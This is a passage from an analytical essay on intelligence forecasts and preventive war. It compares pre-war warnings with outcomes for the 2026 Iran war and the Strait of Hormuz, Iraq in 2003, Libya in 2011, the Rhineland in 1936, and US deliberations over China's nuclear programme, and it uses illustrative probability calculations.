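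After the war began, Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues reported in CNN's *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz* that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Three sources said that senior officials had admitted to lawmakers in classified briefings that they had not planned for a closure in response to the strikes. The White House replied that a detailed planning process had prepared "the entire administration" for any Iranian action. It later said that Trump had known Iran would try to stop shipping and had destroyed many mines and more than 40 mine-laying vessels.

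These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The military had kept plans for the strait for decades, and war games show what the players expected, though many of those players had served earlier presidents. The 2026 administration also had a plan to destroy Iran's minelayers, but it seems to have lacked a usable plan in case ships still could not pass. On 12 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that naval escorts for tankers had always been part of the planning. The same day Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the navy was "simply not ready" to provide them, because all its forces were busy attacking Iran. If the escorts needed ships that were already committed elsewhere, the plan could not work in the first weeks, when it mattered most.

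The way Trump made the decision left few people to notice this. Officials from the Treasury and Energy departments attended some meetings, but Cohen and colleagues found that these officials' forecasts had been secondary. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) blames cuts to the National Security Council, whose staff normally make departments reconcile their plans. The meeting on 11 February was also kept small to prevent leaks, and most of the cabinet did not know about it.

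### Four assumptions that failed

Business Standard identifies four beliefs that may explain why the warnings had so little effect. The White House has not published its planning, so the evidence for these beliefs is mostly officials' public statements.

Trump may have expected Iran's government to fall before it could close the strait. Netanyahu had assured him that it could be toppled, and in January American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a single raid. But Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March, and the Revolutionary Guards kept control of the country. Trump had also expected Iran to give in under pressure, but it did not.

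Some officials believed that Iran would not close the strait because its own oil exports passed through it. In June 2025 Rubio called closure "economic suicide" for Iran. His argument assumed that Iran would have to stop all traffic. Instead, Iran attacked other countries' ships and let its own tankers through for weeks, until the United States began blockading Iranian ports in April. The blockade then imposed much of the cost Rubio had predicted. Iran still refused to reopen the strait on American terms, so it was evidently willing to bear far more economic pain than he had supposed.

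Rubio had also predicted that "the whole world" would turn against Iran if it closed the strait. In March Trump said many countries would send warships, but no ally from outside the region volunteered. Britain and France are leading a coalition willing to help police the strait once the United States and Iran agree to reopen it. In May Trump launched an operation to rescue stranded tankers, then abandoned it after a day because Saudi Arabia feared escalation.

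Finally, Pentagon planners expected Iran to rely mainly on mines. In June 2025 Admiral Brad Cooper, who was about to take charge of American forces in the Middle East, discussed mines and minesweepers at a Senate hearing but did not mention drones. He suggested that the military could reopen the strait in "weeks and months". Iran used fewer mines than expected, perhaps because American forces had attacked its boats, and instead threatened ships from the shore with missiles and cheap drones. Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea this way since late 2023.

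Accounts differ on how well the planners understood drones. A former senior official told Business Standard that in war games under President Biden, drones had not played such a large part in closing the strait. One of CNN's sources said that missile and drone attacks on crowded shipping lanes were treated as one of the biggest risks in recent games, and Caine reportedly named both weapons in his warnings. Someone in the military evidently understood the threat, but this did not lead to a way to protect tankers.

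The four beliefs probably seemed safer together than they were, because each could make up for the failure of another. If the government survived, it might not dare to close the strait, and if it closed the strait, the navy could clear the mines or allies could help. If an adviser gave each belief a 70% chance of being right (an invented figure) and treated them as independent, the chance that all four would fail would be 0.3^4, or less than 1%. But a single cause could undermine several of them. Attacking the government gave Iran's leaders a reason to accept economic losses, and it made the war look to allies like one that the United States had chosen. Drones let Iran keep its own tankers moving and made escorts too dangerous.

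### How Iran's restraint in June 2025 misled

When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran threatened to act in the Strait of Hormuz but did not close it. According to Cohen and colleagues, administration officials took this as evidence that Iran would not close the strait in 2026 either. Iran had also backed down after late 2011, when President Obama secretly warned Khamenei that interference in the strait would bring a severe military response. Ross concluded that Iran would not risk its leaders' survival for the strait.

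That conclusion held only while the leaders expected to survive if they showed restraint. The 2025 American strikes were limited to nuclear sites. The 2026 attack killed the supreme leader on the first day while Trump called on Iranians to overthrow the government, so what had deterred the leaders from closing the strait had already happened. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, told Business Standard that the aim of regime change was "why the Iranians closed the strait".

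A small calculation shows how much an analyst should have learned from June 2025. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three theories about Iran began the year equally likely:

- It never closes the strait.
- It closes the strait only when its government's survival is at stake.
- It closes the strait after any major attack.

Iran's restraint ruled out the third theory but fitted the other two equally well. The chance of closure therefore fell from a third to zero for another limited strike, but only from two-thirds to a half for an attack on the government itself. Officials seem to have applied the estimate for a limited strike to an attack on the government.

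Vance identified the difference when he warned about a government fighting for its survival. That difference is also a reason to doubt how well the war-game participants foresaw events. If they predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz after any major American attack, the June strikes arguably proved them wrong, which probably made their warning easier to dismiss eight months later.

### Warnings and outcomes by early December 2026

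The war has stopped and restarted several times. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and a deal in June briefly lifted both Iran's restrictions and the American blockade. Fighting resumed on 8 July. By late August Trump had moved from bombing to economic pressure, but clashes in the strait grew again in the autumn. The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* reports that the US has lost 69 drones since February, including roughly a quarter of its Reaper fleet.

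Accounts differ on how open the Strait of Hormuz is. On 4 December the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that it would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The US military says that its escorted lanes are safe. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports both a tracking service's count of 5.4 crossings a day, 6% of normal, and the military's figure of more than 4,000 protected crossings in recent months. The tracking service counts only ships that broadcast their position, and captains who fear Iranian missiles have good reason to stop broadcasting. If the 4,000 crossings took place over about six months, they would average 22 a day, which is about four times the tracking service's count but still only about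 a quarter of normal.

Crude exports have recovered more than shipping. In late November, the advocacy group AVDD reported in its press digest, *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, that Gulf crude exports were back to pre-war levels by some measures, though exports of refined products were still low. Iran's Revolutionary Guards say that much of the recovery comes from pipelines that bypass the strait and from emergency reserves.

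The table compares the main warnings with what had happened by early December, unless a cell gives another date.

| Subject | Forecast before the war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's leadership | Gabbard: a harder-line successor. Intelligence council: the system would survive. | Mojtaba Khamenei rules, and observers believe him to be more hardline than his father. |
| Shipping | Gabbard and Caine: Iran would probably disrupt the strait. Israel: Iran would be too weak to close it. | Iran attacks ships that cross without its permission. Monitors counted between 17 and 28 attacks in November. |
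| Oil flows | Gabbard and Vance: disrupted energy markets and higher fuel prices. | Crude exports are recovering, but CBS News puts prices well over 30% above their pre-war level. |
| US blockade | No published forecast. | American forces have redirected 163 ships. Iran still insists on its conditions. |
| Casualties | Senior officers: American casualties. Vance: casualties beyond calculation. | By late August, about 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members dead and 756 Americans wounded, according to Ynet. |
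| Weapons stockpiles | Senior officers and Vance: serious strain. | CNN's sources called them "dangerously low" in August. |
| Nuclear programme | Gabbard: a successor keener on nuclear weapons. Israel: a chance to dismantle the programme. | Unresolved. No public evidence shows whether Iran has decided to build a bomb. |
| Inspections | No published forecast. | Iran had barred inspectors from its bombed sites before the war. In February they could not confirm the state of its uranium stockpile. |
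| Regional alliances | Gabbard: attacks on allies, and doubts about American reliability. Israel: little chance of attacks on American interests in neighbouring countries. | Iran hit several Gulf states, and four of them struck back. The Houthis have attacked Saudi Arabia. |

The evidence on alliances is mixed. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain have fought Iran, so they do not appear to have deserted the United States. But Gulf governments have told American officials that a shortage of advanced air defences could leave them exposed if the war escalates. Bahrain's economy is on course to shrink by 11.3% this year, and the Emirates have already had to rescue Bahrain with $5.3 billion.

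### Scoring the forecasts

Analysts foresaw the main effects, including the closure of the strait and the government's survival. They also made at least one forecast that now looks too optimistic. On 12 February they told Trump's advisers that the United States could cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but nine months later Iran could still attack ships and keep the Gulf states on alert. The analysts might reply that they called the aim achievable without promising that this campaign would achieve it.

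Trump appears to have accepted that Iran might close the strait, but not that he would be unable to reopen it. The Journal's sources say that he acknowledged the risk to the strait, and the White House says that he knew Iran would try to stop shipping. But he thought that Iran would give in first and that the military could cope. In March he said of Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, "Nobody expected that. We were shocked!" John Bolton, his former national security adviser, finds it "impossible to believe" that the closure surprised him, since they had discussed the danger in Trump's first term. Bolton has long favoured overthrowing Iran's government, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the warnings against trying.

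The government planned for a closure by mines and was unprepared for the one that happened.

People outside the government cannot judge how well calibrated the analysts were, because the leaks contain words such as "likely" but no percentages. No published account gives an estimate of how long a closure would last or how much it would cost. Trump needed such an estimate more than another warning that a closure might happen.

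The lasting effect may be larger than anyone predicted. *War has changed the Gulf* reports American assessments from June that Iran could now close the strait whenever it chose, and that the war had changed its leaders' view of how useful this was. The warnings reported so far describe the closure as a reply to an attack and do not mention that Iran might learn from it how to exert pressure in peacetime. Iran also lost goodwill in China and the Gulf by closing the strait, which may make its leaders more reluctant to close it again.

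### The case for the war

Defenders of the war say it has badly weakened a dangerous enemy. The operation's stated aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, its navy, its ability to arm allied militias and its capacity to build nuclear weapons (NDTV, *US Intel Warned Iran Regime Change 'Unlikely' Even After War*). The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the fighting had devastated Iran's military (Ben Ari, 2026, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*). By 11 November the US military said the blockade had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil. Trump now argues that the United States needs neither a deal nor more bombing, because the blockade is enough to contain Iran.

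Defenders of the war also think that critics give too much weight to oil prices. Wright described the disruption as short-term pain for long-term gain, and expected the war to make energy supplies more secure for decades. Trump wrote in March that keeping nuclear weapons from Iran mattered far more to him than the price of oil. Under the decision rule, that argument depends on how likely a nuclear attack was and how much of that risk the war has removed, and defenders have not published an estimate of either.

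Netanyahu argued that Iran could make missiles and drones much faster and more cheaply than the United States could make interceptors, so each year of delay would have made a war more expensive. Everyone at the February meeting accepted the facts behind this argument. But the war has also used up American munitions. *Gen. Caine warns Trump* (Isaacson, 2026) relays a CNN report that Caine raised the depletion of precision weapons and air defences with Trump in late July. Trump has called reports of shortages "treasonous". To know whether the attack improved the balance, a reviewer would need to compare how fast each side can now rebuild, and neither side publishes those figures.

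Events may still go against some forecasts. The intelligence council called a change of government unlikely, and even if Iran's government fell next year, that would not prove the council wrong. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. That forecast has held so far, but Trump said on 4 December that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense", so it may soon be tested again.

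Gabbard's warning about nuclear weapons will take the longest to check. Ali Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against them. His son has more reason to want a bomb, but less freedom to build one while American and Israeli aircraft can return. No one can now test Vance's alternative. The United States was still negotiating with Iran when the attack began, but Rubio, who was not eager for war, did not believe Iran would agree to a deal.

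## Estimating what follows the fall of a government

After Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, Bashar al-Assad could decide not to retaliate, and his army obeyed him. Removing a government removes the people who could make such a decision and enforce it. What happens next depends on how thousands of officers, clerics, tribal leaders and foreign officials react to one another, which can go on for decades. The chain of second-order effects is therefore usually longer than after a strike on a single site.

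An adviser has to predict who will keep order once the police stop working, who will end up in power, what the neighbours will do, and where the old government's weapons and soldiers will go. The answers depend on one another. If nobody keeps order, families turn to militias for protection. Neighbouring states then pay the militias they like, and unemployed soldiers join them with their rifles. Any new government has to fight the militias or share power with them.

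An attack meant to topple a government may fail to do so, as in Iran in 2026. Iraq's government did fall in 2003, and American analysts had written down what they expected to follow.

### What American analysts expected in Iraq

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing mainly that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. Two months earlier, the National Intelligence Council had finished two classified papers on the aftermath, one about Iraq and the other about the region. Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer who supervised both, writes in *Sometimes the CIA is Right* (The National Interest) that he started them himself because he could see in 2002 that the administration was determined to go to war. The people deciding on the war had not asked for either paper, though a State Department office agreed to put its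 name to the request.

The National Intelligence Council's *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003) covers the first three to five years after Saddam. The analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to split apart, but saw a "significant chance" that Iraqi groups would fight one another unless an occupying force prevented it. Sunni Arabs, who had long dominated the state, would face losing their position, and the Shia majority would want power to match its numbers. Kurds might seize the northern oilfields. Saddam's victims would take revenge on his supporters. Building a democracy would be slow and probably turbulent.

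The forecasters expected Iraqis to tolerate foreign troops for the first weeks or months, when they would most need food and safety. After that, attitudes would depend on whether the troops kept order and how quickly they handed over power. They thought Iraqis would widely reject an indefinite occupation under a foreign officer.

The analysts also described a simulation from July 2002, in which Middle East specialists played Iraqi factions, neighbouring states and the United Nations at an imaginary peace conference. The exercise suggested that political change would require an extremely large American force for a long time. When the American side committed few troops, the players ended up with a regime dominated by Sunni officers.

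In the regional paper, according to an Associated Press report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the analysts expected al-Qaeda to treat the invasion as a chance to step up its attacks, and Iran to try to shape the new Iraq. They thought Iran would be more likely to cooperate if it felt less threatened, and doubted that destroying Iraq's weapons would persuade other governments in the region to give up theirs.

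In August 2002 the CIA had already sent the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense and others a much more alarming list. "The Perfect Storm", a paper in *Iraq Papers for the Principals Committee* (2002), described Iran building a network of Iraqi allies, al-Qaeda finding safe havens in Iraq, and the Taliban recovering in Afghanistan while American forces were busy elsewhere. All of this happened. But the paper also described the fall of the Jordanian monarchy, an Arab oil embargo, a Turkish occupation of northern Iraq and Egypt suspending its peace treaty with Israel, none of which happened.

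The National Security Council had asked for worst cases, and the analysts warned that they had gone beyond what they would normally call plausible. They gave no probabilities. Sherman Kent objected to estimates of this kind because a reader cannot tell the likely disasters from the remote ones. The paper's correct warnings are therefore weak evidence of its analysts' skill at forecasting, though it could have served as a list of things to prepare for.

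### How the forecasts held up

The table compares the main forecasts of January 2003 with what happened. The terrorism forecast comes from the regional paper and the others from the paper on Iraq.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Factional violence | A significant chance, unless an occupying force prevented it | Sectarian killing reached the scale of a civil war in 2006 and 2007 |
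| Resistance | Growing hostility to a long occupation; guerrilla war possible | An insurgency began within months |
| Unity of Iraq | Unlikely to split apart | Iraq remained one state, though the Islamic State group seized about a third of it in 2014 |
| Political Islam | Relatively weak, which would help democracy; might grow if recovery was slow and foreign troops stayed | An alliance of mainly religious Shia parties came first in both elections of 2005 |
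| Terrorism | A rise after the invasion, easing over three to five years | Attacks were still rising sharply in 2006 |
| Oil | Output up from 2.4 to 3.1 million barrels a day within months, if the war did little damage | Sabotage and fighting kept output below its pre-war level four years later |
| Refugees | The UN refugee agency expected a war centred on Baghdad to displace 900,000 people within Iraq and send 1.45 million abroad | Few people fled the invasion, but millions fled the later violence |
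| Banned weapons | Finding them all would be an urgent task | Iraq had no stockpiles |

The analysts did best at forecasting factional violence. They identified which groups would fight, over what grievances and under what condition. They also correctly predicted that foreign troops would become less welcome over time.

How well they foresaw the insurgency is harder to judge. When the Senate Intelligence Committee published the 2003 papers in 2007, Republican senators objected that they "barely mentioned" a Sunni insurgency. Truthdig's *Senators Shame Bush Over Prewar Intelligence*, which reprints a New York Times article, reports that the Democratic majority voted to keep this point out of the committee's text. The Republicans were largely right about the paper on Iraq. It raises guerrilla war against the coalition only in its closing sentence, which says that former members of the regime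 might join terrorists or fight on their own. That was a good description of what happened, but a policymaker who read only the summary would have missed it.

The analysts did worse on timing and scale. They expected the terrorist threat to ease during a period when it grew. In their 2006 estimate, printed by the Los Angeles Times as *‘The Iraq Jihad Is Shaping a New Generation of Terrorist Leaders’*, the American agencies judged that the global jihadist movement was still spreading. The analysts gave no figures for factional violence. Their phrase "significant chance" could describe a few hundred deaths or the more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians who died violently by the end of 2011.

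The paper on Iraq was also weak on new armed groups. It concentrates on organisations that already mattered, such as the two Kurdish parties, the exile groups and the tribes. The Mahdi Army, a militia loyal to the young Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, formed after the invasion, and a small jihadist network under the Jordanian Abu Musab al-Zarqawi grew into al-Qaeda in Iraq and later the Islamic State. In January 2007, *Prospects for Iraq's Stability*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, described "civil war" as too narrow a term because Shia groups were also fighting each other and criminals were adding to the violence.

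The analysts misjudged political Islam because they were describing Iraq under Saddam, whose police had crushed religious movements, and the invasion was about to remove those police. Pillar's team partly recognized the problem, noting that repression might explain why no fundamentalist movement had emerged. Argentina's leaders made the same error before they seized the Falklands, relying on conditions that their own action would change.

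The paper's biggest gap was that its analysts chose not to project how an occupying force would behave, so they could not forecast the effects of its decisions. They noted that the regular army was less tainted than Saddam's security services and could help keep order. They also warned that discharging many soldiers would add to unemployment, which might already be as high as 50%. In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American head of the occupation authority, dissolved the army and barred senior members of Saddam's Ba'th party from public jobs. Several hundred thousand men with military training lost their posts.

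### What leaders did with the forecasts

Scores of officials in the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and Congress received the papers, and the distribution list is public. There is much less evidence that the papers changed anything. A review led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, found that forecasts about Iraq after Saddam, "although largely accurate, had little or no impact on policy deliberation", as the blog post *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence on Prewar Assessments* (2007) quotes it. In the excerpts that the CIA published, the same review called the agencies' analysis of Iraq's weapons, which the administration used to make its case for the war, seriously flawed.

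President Bush said in 2007 that he had weighed the risks and that only some of the things he had been warned about had happened, according to Dawn. That answer is partly fair, given the mixed record in the table, but he does not seem to have thought the warnings that came true were likely. According to a British record of their meeting on 31 January 2003, Bush told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that fighting between Iraq's religious and ethnic groups was unlikely, and Blair agreed.

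Other leaders were just as hopeful in public. Days before the invasion, Vice President Dick Cheney said Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators, although intelligence agencies had warned of serious resistance from Ba'thists, jihadists and Arab nationalists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. Cheney's prediction was not absurd for the first few weeks. Pillar's analysts had also allowed for a welcome, but they expected it to fade.

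On 26 February 2003, Bush argued in a speech that a free Iraq would encourage democracy across the Middle East. In a classified paper dated the same day, the State Department's intelligence staff doubted that it would. The Los Angeles Times' *Democracy Domino Theory 'Not Credible'* reports that nobody could say whether Bush had seen the paper.

The clearest disagreement over planning was about how many troops were needed. On 25 February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to imagine that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war, and he said Iraq had no record of fighting between ethnic militias like that in Bosnia.

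Pillar's analysts had also written that Sunnis and Shia had mostly lived together peacefully, but they feared violence because they thought Saddam's repression had done much to suppress it. Wolfowitz's other argument treated defeating an army and keeping order as the same task. The number of troops needed to defeat an army depends mainly on that army, while the number needed to keep order depends on how many people, ministries and weapons depots there are to protect. A rule of thumb drawn from Bosnia and Kosovo is 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 480,000 for Iraq's 24 million people. The United States had about 150,000 soldiers there after the invasion, or roughly six per 1,000.

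The smaller force could not guard even the obvious targets. In April 2003 American soldiers protected the oil ministry while looters stripped most other ministries, and people carried off explosives and weapons from unguarded army depots. Shinseki's larger force might not have succeeded either, since it was never tried and a larger occupation might have provoked more resentment.

The Senate Intelligence Committee took four years to publish its review. Two Republicans joined the Democrats in a 10–5 vote to release it, but members disagreed about what it showed and gave their judgements in separate statements. Jay Rockefeller, the Democratic chairman, said in the committee's *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report* (2007) that the administration had plenty of warning but had not planned for any of the dangers. According to The Nation's *Dems Wimp Out on Bush & Prewar Intelligence*, Senator Dianne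 Feinstein wrote that decisions on troop numbers and on purging Ba'th party members "flatly ignored" the analysts, and that officials had dismissed advice to engage Iran.

Rockefeller's claim goes too far, because American planners did prepare for hunger, large numbers of refugees, burning oil wells and chemical attacks, which the analysts had also worried about. Most of these disasters did not happen, at least not during the invasion. The government planned for the war's immediate emergencies but neglected the struggle for power that followed.

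Kit Bond, the committee's senior Republican, complained that its conclusions singled out the forecasts that seemed important in hindsight. Hindsight does encourage such selection, and Pillar had his own reputation to defend when he wrote that the analysts had mostly been right. Readers can correct for this by grading each paper in full, since the committee published them. Analysts foresaw factional violence and the growth of Iranian influence, but they clearly underestimated how long the terrorist threat would last. They wrote almost no probabilities, so nobody can score how well they judged likelihood. Bush and Blair seem not to have believed that factional violence was likely, and the occupation was not ready for it.

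### The British warnings

Britain joined the invasion as the junior partner, and its leaders received similar warnings. The official British inquiry into the war, under the former civil servant Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq before the invasion. Intelligence chiefs had also warned Blair that the war would increase the threat from al-Qaeda. The inquiry rejected Blair's claim that nobody could have known in advance what difficulties would follow.

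The inquiry called British preparations for the aftermath "wholly inadequate". British officials had assumed that the United States would have a good plan, that the United Nations would authorise the work and that other countries would share the burden. They had little control over any of these. A government that joins an ally's war takes on the second-order effects of the ally's decisions, so its advisers cannot estimate S until they have seen the ally's plan for the aftermath and judged whether it would work.

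Unlike the Senate committee, Chilcot's team could question Blair and read notes he had sent to Bush. It found that Blair knew the risks in general terms but had not made his support depend on a credible plan. This was a different failing from not believing in the risks, and more intelligence would not have corrected it.

### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 Libyan government forces were advancing on Benghazi, the centre of a revolt against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled for over forty years. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and French, British and American aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces. The air campaign continued until the rebels overthrew him. By 2014 rival governments and their militias were at war.

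In 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee published a harsh report on Britain's part in the Libya intervention. It concluded that the government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated and that the rebels included a significant Islamist element. It also concluded that the limited aim of protecting civilians had drifted into regime change without a strategy for what came afterwards. It listed the results as economic collapse, militia warfare, a migrant crisis, the spread of Gaddafi's weapons across the region and the growth of the Islamic State in North Africa. Britain spent about £320 million on bombing and £25 million on reconstruction.

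British leaders had the Iraq war as a warning, and they avoided one of its mistakes by not sending an occupying army to Libya. But that left nobody to disarm the militias. Some of the fighters who had served Gaddafi went home to Mali with their weapons, and in 2012 they helped start a rebellion there.

The Foreign Office defended the intervention by arguing that Gaddafi was unpredictable and had the means and motive to carry out his threats. People would also have died without the intervention. Even if Gaddafi had spared most of Benghazi, the revolt might have become a long civil war, as happened in Syria, where Western governments did not bomb Assad's forces in 2011 and hundreds of thousands of people died. It would therefore be wrong to blame the bombing for every later death in Libya.

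However, this reply applies better to the first day of the campaign than to the rest of it. The committee noted that the aircraft had secured Benghazi within about 24 hours. Stopping the advance and helping the rebels to win were separate decisions, and only the second required an estimate of who would govern Libya. The committee thought Britain could have used the pause to seek a political settlement. Gaddafi might have refused one, but trying would have done far less harm than the collapse of the state.

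### Estimating the cost of a collapse

In the simple example used for the decision rule, an action was worth taking only if S, its expected second-order harm, was below 20. For the fall of a government, S depends heavily on how long disorder lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of serious disorder, which would do 8 units of harm a year. S would be 8 if the disorder lasted two years, 20 if it lasted five, and 40 if it lasted ten. A planner who correctly predicts disorder but expects it to be short can therefore still make the wrong decision.

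The chance that disorder ends in any given year is therefore worth estimating separately. If it is 10%, disorder lasts ten years on average. Removing a government may also remove more of the danger than a raid would. If it removes 50% instead of 30%, the limit on S in the same example rises from 20 to 40. But ten years of disorder would use up all of that, and an invasion's direct costs would far exceed the 10 units the example allows.

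An adviser also has to forecast what their own government will do. Suppose the chance of disorder is 20% if the occupiers send enough troops and keep the old army on the payroll, and 60% if they do not. A leader may hear the 20% and approve the plan. But if there is only a one in four chance that the government will do both, the overall chance of disorder is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60%, or 50%. Pillar's team could not make this calculation, because they left the occupiers' policies out of their paper. In a paper dated 26 February, three weeks before the invasion, the Defense Intelligence Agency (2003) assumed that an interim authority would already be in place and working to keep Iraq whole. No such authority existed in April 2003, when the looting took place.

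Paired forecasts would have been more useful, such as one of the likely violence if the Americans kept the army and another if they dissolved it. The adviser can then ask the planners who will guard the weapons depots on the first night, who will pay the soldiers at the end of the first month, and which local leaders have agreed to work with the occupiers. If nobody can give a name or a budget, the adviser should use the 60% figure.

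## Estimating how other states respond, and the cost of not acting

Even if an occupation is well planned, other governments have to decide whether they could be attacked next, whether they now need nuclear weapons or a stronger ally, and whether they might attack a rival of their own. Their reactions belong in S, the expected second-order cost, although they come more slowly than retaliation. Not attacking also affects what other states do. If a rival gets nuclear weapons, its neighbours may want them too, which adds to L, the cost of the disaster that the attack was meant to prevent.

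### Governments that watch

There is little evidence about when an attack frightens other states out of arming and when it drives them to arm. Levy says nobody has yet investigated this question, and a few well-known cases offer support for both effects. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Iran dropped its crash weapons programme, and that December Libya agreed to give up its own. In 2011, when Western aircraft were bombing Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make it easier to invade. North Korea already had nuclear weapons by then, so this may have been more of an excuse than a motive. But any government considering an offer of security in return for its weapons can draw the same conclusion.

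An attack can also set a precedent. American and Israeli officials cited the Osirak raid when they considered striking Iran in 2004. A precedent's influence is hard to measure, because a government that already wants to attack will cite whatever example it can find. An adviser should count only the later attacks that the precedent makes more likely.

The effect on inspections is the least certain. Israel bombed Osirak even though it was an inspected site, so another government might conclude that inspections offer no protection and help an enemy find targets. Iraq and Iran both hid more after they were attacked, but the idea that countries nobody attacked would do the same is only a plausible guess.

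Small changes in these governments' plans can matter because there are many such governments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states could build a bomb, that each has a 5% chance of doing so within twenty years, and that each new nuclear state adds 100 units of expected harm. If an attack raises each state's chance to 7%, it adds 0.2 nuclear states on average, or 20 units of harm. That alone equals the limit on S in the running example. If the attack instead lowers each chance to 3%, S falls by 20. An adviser who cannot tell which is more likely should give a wider range for S rather than leave the effect out.

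### The Rhineland, 1936

On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, German territory near the French border that Germany had promised to keep free of soldiers. Germany made this promise in the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. The introduction to the documents in *British-French appeasement* explains that Germany repeated it in the Locarno pact of 1925, which Britain and Italy guaranteed. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures". Britain refused to support him, and according to New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) the proposal then went no further.

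Lukowitz, in *Great Britain and the Rhineland Crisis of 1936*, concludes that British leaders had little choice. They had a poor moral case for war, since German troops had only entered German territory, and the public mood was against it. Economic sanctions had just failed to stop Italy's aggression in Africa and had made Italy, one of the two guarantors, almost pro-German. Belgium opposed all sanctions, and an unstable French government failed to lead. Levy notes that France worried most about the growth of the German army, while Britain worried most about German air power.

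Scott Silverstone adds a longer-term reason, finding that British leaders feared an unstable and illegitimate peace. In Levy's summary, they also doubted that military action would solve Britain's security problem and expected it to divide the public. In the decision rule, these beliefs correspond to a low r and a high S. Levy considers the argument important but says it needs more testing. Lukowitz's list shows why, since so many things held Britain back that it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

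The case against the British decision rests on the war that followed. Winston Churchill later called the Second World War "The Unnecessary War" and wrote that no war had ever been easier to stop. If a short campaign in 1936 would have ended Hitler's rule, it would have saved tens of millions of lives, and almost any side effect would have been worth accepting. New America's essay argues that nobody of stature in Britain, including Churchill, supported a preventive war at the time. That weakens his claim to foresight, but he could still be right that the war would have been easy to stop.

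Churchill's view requires a high r. Driving the troops back across the Rhine would have left Germany with the same government and factories, free to try again. To prevent the later war, the attack would probably have had to remove Hitler from power, which British and French leaders could not count on. An undated Hoover Institution essay on preventive war identifies 1938 as the clearest missed chance, when Britain and France refused to fight for Czechoslovakia although Germany was far weaker than it would be a year later. Hitler had also annexed Austria that spring, which gave more evidence of his aims. Even so, the essay concedes that this judgment relies on hindsight.

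Britain's restraint affected other states too. In October 1936 Belgium returned to neutrality, which made it harder for France to plan a common defence.

British leaders clearly underestimated the danger of waiting, and no error by anyone else in this history cost as many lives.

### The debate over China's bomb

In the early 1960s President Kennedy probably made the opposite mistake about China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American debate from declassified files. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the decade. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable".

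Much of the fear of a Chinese bomb was about how third countries would respond. In 1961 a State Department report predicted that a Chinese bomb would make communism look like the future, so that neighbours would give way to China and loosen their ties with the United States. CIA analysts expected that some states would build bombs to match their rivals. George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested encouraging India, and perhaps helping it, to test a bomb before China did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk vetoed the idea, saying that helping to spread nuclear weapons "would start us down a jungle path from which I see no exit".

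In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to put pressure on China, from propaganda and blockades to a South Korean invasion of North Korea and a small nuclear strike. General Curtis LeMay, who had argued for bombing Cuba six months earlier, signed the covering memo, which called open military force unrealistic. It warned that China might break a test ban it signed under pressure, and that an American attack carried a strong risk of retaliation. But the chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence".

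Kennedy therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China. In July 1963 he told his envoy W. Averell Harriman to ask whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Kennedy had even considered giving up a planned NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet government disliked because West Germany would share in it. Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained", because whoever lacked them shouted the loudest. This may have been an excuse, since he could hardly plot against a fellow communist state, but it proved a better forecast than Kennedy's.

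The United States also made plans for acting without the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's plan for a conventional air attack needed so many flights that the Joint Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear one. In September 1963 the son of Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, offered commandos for a raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down, and said he did not want another Bay of Pigs.

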